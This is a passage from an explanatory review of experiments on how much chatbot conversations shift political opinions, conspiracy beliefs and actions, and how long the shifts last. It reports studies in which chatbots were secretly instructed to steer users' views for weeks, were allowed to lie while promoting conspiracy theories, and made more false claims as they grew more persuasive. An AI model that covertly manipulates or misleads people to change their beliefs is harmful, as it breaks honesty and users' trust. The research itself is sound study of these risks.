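# From short chatbot experiments to claims about the effects of AI persuasion on society

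## What does a short chatbot experiment measure?

Researchers who study AI persuasion want to know whether conversations with chatbots change what people think, especially about politics. A chatbot here is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that uses a large language model to answer written messages. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people, usually for pay, and randomly assign them to a message or a conversation within a questionnaire. These conversations last a few minutes and shift opinions by amounts that are large for political persuasion. Public opinion forms under different conditions, in which people decide for themselves whether to talk politics with a chatbot, forget much of what they heard, and keep using the same program for months.

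Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the two situations in one sample of 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Their topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of the policy whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group spent the same weeks with an unmodified chatbot and then, inside a survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The single open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as the eight weeks of hidden argument. Nearly all published findings on AI persuasion come from open, assigned conversations like that one.

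### The standard design

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical experiment, on immigration. The researchers recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had instructed to argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They had also instructed it to use plain language, listen, build rapport and anticipate objections. The exchanges were short, with participants typing a median of just under 100 words and the chatbot a median of 258. A control group instead watched a video unrelated to immigration. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated three immigration policies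 on five-point scales, and the researchers compared the groups' average ratings.

Many studies also ask the same questions before the conversation and give the control group its own chat. In a survey by Velez and colleagues, participants answered three questions about basic income, chatted about either basic income or, in the control group, their impressions of autumn, and then answered the three questions again.

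Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. Because the control group has a neutral chat, both groups spend time typing to a machine and answer the same questions twice, so any change those activities cause appears in both groups and cancels out. The first round of answers shows where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise and lets the researchers have the chatbot argue for the opposite side. The subtraction leaves the average change that this conversation caused in these people's answers just after it ended.

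Suppose researchers assign 500 people to a persuasive chat and 500 to a neutral one, and everyone rates a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The persuasive group's average rises from 40 to 46, and the neutral group's rises from 40 to 41. The effect is 6 minus 1, or 5 percentage points (here, points on the rating scale). Because other studies may use five-point or seven-point scales, researchers compare results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If the SD of the ratings is 25 points, the effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 SD.

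Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 SD for the open conversation and 0.034 SD for the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, or about half a point and a twentieth of a point on the five-point scale. They also treated one of their questions as an imaginary referendum, counting supporters as voting yes and everyone else, including the undecided, as voting no. The open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, meaning that 21 more people in every hundred were on the side the chatbot had argued for. The hidden persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which chance alone could easily produce. The half-point move on the scale and the 21-point swing in the vote describe the same change in opinion, but the swing sounds far larger because a person who goes from undecided to mildly in favour counts as a whole vote gained.

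Outside a survey, people often never receive the message they were assigned. Suppose the chatbot raised the policy with only 250 of its 500 people, and the group as a whole still ended 5 points above the control group. Those 5 points are the average effect of being assigned to the persuasive group, whether or not a person heard the argument. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. If the 250 who didn't hear the argument were unaffected, the whole change came from the other 250, and the average effect on them was 5 divided by 0.5, or 10 points. This calculation is valid only if assignment affects people solely through hearing the argument, and if it never stops someone from hearing it who otherwise would have.

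Velez and colleagues made this calculation for the hidden persuasion. Assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 SD by that increase gives, allowing for rounding, an effect of 0.068 SD on those reached. That is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the hidden arguments explains only part of the tenfold gap.

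### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller, in a 1992 book on the origins of mass opinion, split persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, and only then can accept or reject it. Chen and colleagues built their assessment of chatbots on this distinction, and it fits the arithmetic above:

effect of assignment = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

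A survey experiment holds the first factor close to one, because the researchers pay participants and put the conversation directly in front of them. The result therefore estimates only the second factor. That is what a psychologist needs to study which arguments people find convincing, but an election forecast needs both factors. The first is hard to raise. Chen and colleagues point out that campaigns spend heavily on advertising, canvassing and phone banks just to get voters' attention.

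Donald Kinder, another political scientist, objected in 2007 that experiments on mass communication in general remove the main obstacle to persuasion, "an inattentive audience, lost in the affairs of private life" (quoted in Barabas and Jerit, 2010, *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*). Who receives a message may also be linked to how much it persuades them. Velez and colleagues note that the people most likely to bring up politics with a chatbot are the politically engaged, whose attitudes tend to be the hardest to change. If so, multiplying the average effect from a survey experiment by the number of people who receive the message would overestimate the total effect, even if that number were accurate.

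### Five ways a result may fail to carry over

External validity is the degree to which a result holds beyond the study that produced it. A standard textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, which Barabas and Jerit rely on, lists four things that may vary: people, settings, treatments and outcomes. For persuasion, time is a useful fifth.

Critics usually start with the people in the study. Those who sign up for paid studies may be more attentive or more easily persuaded than those who do not. A sample that mirrors the population addresses part of this concern but none of the other four. Barabas and Jerit make this point against colleagues who treat a nationally representative sample as proof of external validity.

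Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to take part, know that a researcher is studying them, and have nothing else competing for their attention during the task. They may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly.

The treatment in a study can be too strong, because the chatbot argues only one side of one question. In ordinary life, people also hear from opponents, and a chatbot without special instructions has no assigned side. The treatment can also be too weak. Velez and colleagues point out that participants usually use an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas people at home use a familiar one, which may remember earlier conversations and could return to a subject for weeks. We can't tell from the design alone which of these differences is larger, and their eight-week experiment tried to find out.

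The outcome is nearly always an answer on a scale. A person can move half a point towards a policy without the change ever affecting how they vote or any other choice they make. Most studies measure the answer within minutes, and the many without a follow-up cannot show whether a change lasts. Chen and colleagues followed up after five weeks, and 3,412 of their 5,198 participants answered again.

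### The same gap before AI

None of this is specific to chatbots. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland published an article in *American Psychologist* on how to reconcile the conflicting results of experiments and surveys on attitude change. Barabas and Jerit cite it for the argument that experiments tend to show larger effects because they expose everyone to the message, while real life does not. Half a century after Hovland's article, they tested this by comparing the effects found in survey experiments with those of real news.

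Their first case was Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. On 23 April 2007, its trustees announced that its finances had crossed a threshold that triggered an official warning. In March, two polling firms had given some respondents a short text with the essential facts: Medicare's reserve fund would run out in 2018, and the fund for Social Security, the state pension, in 2040. The firms asked which programme would run short first and how sound respondents thought Medicare was. After the announcement, they put the same questions to people who had not seen the text. The second case, in the autumn of 2008, was a new citizenship test for immigrants. For this case, the survey experiment used a mock news story with a photograph of new citizens taking the oath. The questions were whether the government had designed a new test and whether immigrants take jobs from people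 already in the country.

Barabas and Jerit could thus compare the effect of the text in the survey, the change in the public as a whole after the real news, and the change among people likely to have seen that news minus the change among everyone else. All figures below are in percentage points, meaning people per hundred, and a plus sign marks movement in the direction of the survey text.

| Question | Survey experiment | Whole public after the news | Exposed compared with unexposed |
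|---|---|---|---|
| Knows Medicare runs short first (first firm) | +15 | −2 | +13 |
| Knows Medicare runs short first (second firm) | +22 | +3 | +9 |
| Knows of the new citizenship test | +15 | +1 | +11 |
| Believes Medicare is in crisis (first firm) | +11 | 0 | +8 |
| Doubts Medicare's future benefits (second firm) | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| Thinks immigrants unlikely to take jobs | +6 | 0 | +2 |

The news coverage had almost no effect on the public as a whole. Only about three in ten people used a news source that carried the facts. Among those people, knowledge rose by 11 points on average, compared with 17 in the survey experiments, and beliefs shifted by 1 point on average, compared with 7. Barabas and Jerit suspect that survey respondents process what they read more thoroughly and draw conclusions from it, while people who see the same fact on the evening news only remember it.

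The right-hand column deserves less trust than the left. People chose their own news sources, one of the exposed groups had only 53 members, and the second firm had not asked about news habits, so a college degree served as a proxy for exposure. Barabas and Jerit estimate that even if real news had changed beliefs as much as the survey text did, there was about a 17% chance that all three comparisons would have missed it. Six comparisons also don't establish that effects on beliefs shrink more than effects on knowledge. Barabas and Jerit's own conclusion was fairly favorable. They found a survey experiment to be a reasonable guide to what people learn if the message reaches them, but a poor guide to the public at large. Chatbot studies, though, mostly measure attitudes, for which survey experiments were a worse guide.

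Because people had chosen for themselves whether to see the real news, the next step was to randomize exposure both inside and outside the laboratory. *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, 2013) reports a study that did this in Tallahassee, Florida. The study randomly divided 12,000 registered voters who did not subscribe to the local newspaper between a laboratory experiment and a field experiment, which randomizes a treatment while people go about their ordinary lives. In the field experiment, half of the 6,000 households received a free Sunday subscription for a month. All 6,000 were mailed a questionnaire after the second Sunday, and 1,135 returned it. The other 6,000 people were offered $30 to come to a university computer room, and 417 came. Half of these read the four most prominent stories on state politics from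 the same two Sunday papers, then answered the same questions on the spot.

The stories criticized the new governor, Rick Scott, who planned to cut state jobs and benefits. In the laboratory, approval of Scott was 32 per cent in the control group and 23 per cent among those who had read the stories. In the field, it was 26 per cent without the newspaper and 27 per cent with it. Support for cuts to property and business taxes fell by 13 points in the laboratory and by a statistically insignificant 3 points in the field. Of 17 questions, six showed a statistically significant effect only in the laboratory and one only in the field. Most of the rest showed no significant effect in either setting.

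The laboratory and field versions differed in two ways besides the setting. Laboratory participants had the four relevant stories picked out for them, while people at home got a whole newspaper, and no one knows how many households read the stories. The field figure is therefore an effect of assignment, in the terms used above. The delay before participants answered questions also differed. When Jerit and colleagues looked separately at the 448 people in the field who replied soonest, three of the four significant gaps between laboratory and field disappeared. This suggests that part of the laboratory's advantage came from asking early. The evidence is weak, since people chose when to reply and a smaller group makes any gap harder to detect.

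Jerit and colleagues found a more robust pattern when they counted how many of the four stories touched on each question. When no story did, there was no change in either the laboratory or the field. With each additional story, the laboratory effect exceeded the field effect by almost two more points, and all four significant gaps were on questions that three or four stories had covered. When a question closely matches the message, participants can easily see what the study is about, and their answers reflect the relevant attitude while it is fresh. In chatbot experiments, the match is about as close as it can be. Chen and colleagues, for example, told their chatbot to argue for in-state tuition and asked participants for their views on it a few minutes later.

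## How far does one conversation move people?

In the largest experiments, one conversation with a persuasive chatbot moves people's answers by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. The effect tends to grow with the number of factual claims the chatbot makes. Researchers have only recently begun to check whether people who change their answers also change what they do.

### Conspiracy beliefs

An early and difficult test of AI persuasion was whether it could change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that these beliefs meet emotional or social needs, so a few minutes of counterevidence would do little. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had been too weak and too general. They asked 2,190 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and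 the evidence that had convinced them. An AI model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation with some participants, while a control group talked with the chatbot about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%.

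In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated their experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 among people who discussed their theory, and by 1.4 points among a control group who discussed something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, a difference of about 13 points. Of the people who discussed their theory and began on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most believers still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but with less confidence.

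The effect is 0.88 standard deviations (SD), more than twice the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues found for one open conversation about basic income. Part of that gap comes from measuring the effect in SDs. The conspiracy study included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so the starting ratings were all in the upper half of the scale, with an SD of only about 15 points. The conversations then spread the ratings out. In a companion experiment, the SD rose from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 after it, and dividing the 13-point effect by 24.6 gives only about 0.5 SD. The average across studies is also lower. In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the AI Trials Observatory, a continuously updated review of randomized trials. According to Velez and colleagues, it puts the average reduction in conspiracy beliefs at 0.45 SD over nine trials.

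### Policies and candidates

In the largest study of political opinions, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of two to ten turns (one turn is a message from each side). The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points.

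That average includes people who agreed with the chatbot from the start and had little room to move. Among those who initially disagreed, the effect was 15.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training could move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. Studies in which the chatbot always argues against the participant's view, like the one by Velez and colleagues, should therefore find larger effects than studies that assign sides at random, even if the chatbots are equally persuasive.

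It is harder to change people's minds about well-known candidates than about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. A likely reason for the smaller effects in the United States is that Americans already knew a lot about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments with human-written messages in which voters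 were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about.

### Chatbots against advertisements and human persuaders

A 10-point effect is hard to judge without knowing what other kinds of persuasion achieve in the same setting. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. In their first experiment, which had 12,988 participants, the arguments were either for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants or against raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour. Control groups mostly watched an unrelated video.

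The chatbots raised support for the lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for the chatbots and 5.9 for the video. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so Chen and colleagues took the video's result from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

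Their group's previous experiment, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found no significant difference between the chatbot and human advocates. The newer chatbots wrote far more, a median of 614 words compared with 258, but they were also better models. A seven-turn chat also takes much longer than a one-minute video. The result shows that a whole conversation persuades more than a whole advertisement, but not which persuades more per minute of attention.

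Human persuaders who hold the same kind of conversation are a closer comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched British participants in real time with either a person or a chatbot, without telling them which. The conversations covered ten policy positions and lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and competed for cash bonuses.

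| Persuader | Preparation | Effect compared with the neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a tool showing what the AI would have written | 9.7 |
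| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and none exceeded the AI average. Among participants who had initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some of the experiment's conditions favored the chatbot. Everyone had to type, the software blocked pasting, and humans could not start writing until their partner had replied. Participants also didn't know their persuader, so the experiment cannot show how a chatbot compares with a friend or a trusted doctor.

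### Why do the conversations work?

A chatbot could be persuasive because it seems neutral, is patient and polite, writes at length, or has good evidence. To separate these explanations, Costello and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,290 conspiracy believers, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
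| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot relied more on stories and appeals to empathy and lost most of its persuasive power. But the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so disclosing the chatbot's aim may still reduce the effect somewhat. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the effect grew by about 2 points with each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but was still nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust.

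Facts were just as important for political opinions. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between all the versions they tested.

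Counting claims cannot prove that they caused the persuasion, but the contest with human debaters included a more direct test. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a version limited to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. Its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about 7. The restriction changed speed, length and number of claims together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, but the ratings suggest that most of the loss came from giving people less information.

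Two findings seem to contradict this explanation. In the conspiracy experiment, the instruction to keep replies short halved the text, from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, without detectably reducing persuasion. The number of claims fell less sharply, from 26 to 18. In the contest with human persuaders, the effect followed the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40. The restricted AI's effect fell by 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12. If conspiracy beliefs respond at the rate this implies, a drop from 26 claims to 18 would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, which the conspiracy experiment was too small to detect.

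The other finding is harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to argue with information and found no overall benefit. It slightly increased the effect of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Telling a model to use facts evidently does not always make it more persuasive. Some models may already argue with facts when told simply to persuade, or they may follow the instruction in a way that makes their replies worse.

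A back-and-forth conversation persuades people more than a written text does, though the difference is smaller than one might expect. In the 707-issue study, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10.5. The message was short, so some of the difference may come from the extra information in a conversation. Costello and colleagues estimated that a single reply to the participant's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory had 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The plausible range was 58% to 101%, so they couldn't rule out that one such reply works as well as the whole conversation.

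Giving a chatbot personal data about someone makes it only slightly more persuasive. Many people have feared that AI would find the argument that works on each person, since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed in 2016 to target voters individually. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. They gave the chatbot the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and used the same details to select the most promising replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. This is only the gain from knowing something about the person in advance. The chatbots in all these experiments also tailored their replies to what people wrote during the conversation.

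The choice of model matters more, but size is only part of it. In the 707-issue study, models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training, which shapes how a finished model behaves, were 3.5 points apart when compared directly. A small open model was also about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when it drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would work best. An organization therefore doesn't need the largest model to run a persuasive chatbot.

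### Persuasive claims are often less accurate

If chatbots persuade people by giving them information, it matters whether that information is true. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive usually lowered that share. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

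The false claims seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims, and there is little evidence that falsehood itself persuades. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive. The small increase makes this a weak test, but the contest with human persuaders provides similar evidence, since accurate and inaccurate claims there were about equally associated with persuasion.

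Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The chatbot argued either for or against the theory and had permission to lie. Both kinds of chatbot changed beliefs substantially, and neither had a consistent advantage on average, although arguing against the theory produced more large changes. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for conspiracies. Whether a persuasive chatbot informs or misleads people therefore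 depends heavily on the company that trains it and on whoever writes its instructions.

### Long answers need willing readers

If chatbots persuade people through the information they give, these results are harder to apply to everyday life. The effect would depend on how many claims a person reads, so researchers couldn't assume it would be the same size outside the study. Someone who reads one paragraph and changes the subject receives a much weaker form of the message than someone who stays for seven turns.

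Participants in these experiments are given a lot to read. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's replies averaged 294 words each over about six and a half turns, or roughly 1,900 words in all, on a subject the researchers had assigned. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words and participants wrote 68. A chatbot that slips an argument into a conversation about something else has much less space. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation when the persuasion was hidden, compared with 212 when it was open.

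Some evidence suggests that people don't need much encouragement to keep reading. Participants in the 707-issue study could stop after two turns and still receive their full fee, but they continued for an average of seven. The shorter conspiracy conversations worked with fewer than 600 words, a common length for a few chatbot answers. Still, these people had signed up for a study and had already started talking about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues (quoted by Velez and colleagues) say a critical bottleneck is people's willingness to hold demanding political discussions outside a survey.

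### Do changed answers lead to changed actions?

Almost all these experiments end with a rating on a scale. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that also measured actions, with 14,779 British adults who gave 17,950 responses in total. Chatbots tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes, and a control group chatted about a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

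The conversations increased the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organization an extra 4.9% of a bonus payment, and the share who kept a donation with that organization when they could switch it to another charity rose by 11.3 percentage points. The effect on a task in which people could click a button up to 100 times to raise money was small, and it disappeared when the researchers left out one of the petitions. Attitudes in the second experiment shifted fairly modestly, with support for the petition rising by 0.15 SD and support for the organization by 0.18 SD.

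The chatbots that changed people's attitudes most did not collect the most signatures, although they should have if changing attitudes is what makes people sign. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

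These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With only eight strategies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. All eight also had similar effects on signing, between 16 and 24 percentage points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to explain. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, so they do not show that a person's attitude is irrelevant to whether they sign.

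The results for factual information are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, the chatbot increased support for the petition by 0.20 SD when instructed to give facts about the issue, compared with 0.07 under other instructions, but the instruction made almost no difference to signing. In the second experiment, the same strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the chatbot combine all the techniques increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan exactly how they would act and starting with a small request before a larger one also increased signing more than giving facts did.

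Hackenburg and colleagues think this reflects the difference between persuasion and mobilization. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already supported it. Supporters had little reason to change their answer on an attitude scale, but they could be willing to sign a petition they hadn't known about or hadn't got round to signing.

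Costello and colleagues found another mismatch in their conspiracy experiments. Chatbots changed participants' beliefs whether they argued for a theory or against it, but only the arguments against it had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote. People who have become more inclined to believe something may be reluctant to repeat it in public.

Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested chatbots against debaters, also tested them as fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked by text with one of the canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with a chatbot about a neutral topic, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, but neither effect was detectable when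 participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Information can therefore encourage action when it concerns the action itself, even if facts about a political issue do little to increase signatures.

All these actions took little effort, and people could take them within minutes of the conversation. Voting usually happens later, takes more effort and involves a choice between candidates or parties with positions on many issues, so turning attitude ratings into votes is risky. For example, the 21-point swing in the imaginary referendum by Velez and colleagues does not predict a result, because not everybody votes and people's answers on the day may differ from those they gave just after the chat.

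An attitude scale can also miss an electoral effect. Suppose a town has 400 supporters of a proposal and 600 opponents, and half of each group vote, so the proposal loses by 200 votes to 300. If a chatbot converts 50 opponents, half of whom vote, the proposal loses by 225 to 275. If another chatbot changes nobody's opinion but persuades 50 supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, it loses by 250 to 300. Both chatbots reduce the losing margin from 100 votes to 50, but a survey of attitudes would detect only the first one's effect.

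## How much of the change lasts?

Most of the change in people's political opinions disappears within months. In the largest study, about two-fifths of it remained after one month. In the longest follow-up so far, five to ten months after the conversation, about one-seventh remained. To measure retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains, researchers contact participants again, ask the same questions and compare the persuaded group with the control group.

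The shortest follow-ups, at about two weeks, come from two studies of moral judgments: *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The table shows their results alongside those from longer follow-ups in experiments on politics, conspiracy theories and fundraising.

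| Time since the conversation | What researchers measured | Study | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Answers to moral dilemmas | Lyu and colleagues | 59% and 74% |
| 2 weeks | Ratings of immoral acts | Teng and colleagues | No detectable loss |
| 1 month | Agreement with political positions | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 36% and 42% |
| More than 1 month | Preference for Harris or Trump | Lin and colleagues | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
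| 2 months | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues (2024) | All of it, as first reported |
| 4.5 months | Donations to charity | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | None detectable |
| 5 to 10 months | Agreement with policy positions | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 14% |

### Two weeks

Lyu and colleagues had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o before judging it again. The chatbot reasoned from fixed moral rules with some participants and from the consequences of each action with the others. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas alone again. The researchers scored each person on how much rules guided their answers and how much consequences did. Right after the discussions, the two groups were 0.90 SD apart on the rules score and 0.98 SD apart on the consequences score.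 Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. They had shrunk by 41% and 26%, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. Both percentages are rough because the study had so few participants.

Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For acts the chatbot defended, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 just after the conversation, and to 6.81 among the same 47 people two weeks later. Ratings of the control acts, which participants had not discussed in moral terms, fell by the same 0.17 points over those two weeks, so the effect did not grow relative to the control, although Teng and colleagues describe it as growing stronger. The overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer had disappeared by then.

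A somewhat larger study also found no detectable decay, this time in people's willingness to accept that they might be wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI raised this trait by 0.187 points among 400 participants, and that the effect was the same size 14 days later. However, the margin of error is wide enough that nearly half the effect could have been lost.

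### One month

In their study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in another, 42% did. Both remaining effects were statistically significant. At these rates, a 10-point shift on a 100-point scale would shrink to about 4 points after a month.

Changes in preferences between candidates are harder to track over time because they were small to begin with. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversations, and 84% responded. The simpler of their two estimates of retention compares people who had talked with a pro-Harris chatbot with people who had talked with a pro-Trump one. The gap between these groups had shrunk to 26% of its original size, and chance alone could have produced the remaining difference.

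The other method, which Lin and colleagues had chosen in advance, uses differences between individuals. It asks whether the people who moved furthest on the day were still furthest from their starting point a month later:

change after a month = a + b × change on the day + c × starting position

The estimated share of the change that lasts, b, was 0.34, and the result was statistically clear. This method is appealing because it is more sensitive than comparing groups. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, it detected lasting change 85% of the time, while the group comparison did so 41% of the time.

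However, the method no longer compares randomly assigned groups. Suppose a voter's settled position is 60, but she carelessly marks 55 before the conversation, then marks 60 afterwards and again a month later. Nothing has persuaded her, yet her answers look like a five-point change that lasted in full. Including the starting position in the formula doesn't fully remove this problem, and the simulations could not detect it because they treat both ratings on the first day as exact. Lin and colleagues argue that little else could have changed people's minds in the eight minutes or so between those ratings. This is a good reason not to worry about outside events, but it doesn't rule out careless ratings. The 26% from the comparison of groups is therefore the safer figure, although it is imprecise.

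Estimates of how much of the change lasts are imprecise, as participants' answers about how they would vote show. Right after the conversation, participants who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. A month later, the difference was still 3.0 points. The corresponding difference in intended votes for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost exactly zero. It would be odd if one effect had lasted in full while the other vanished, and with effects this small, chance could easily produce that contrast.

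### Five to ten months

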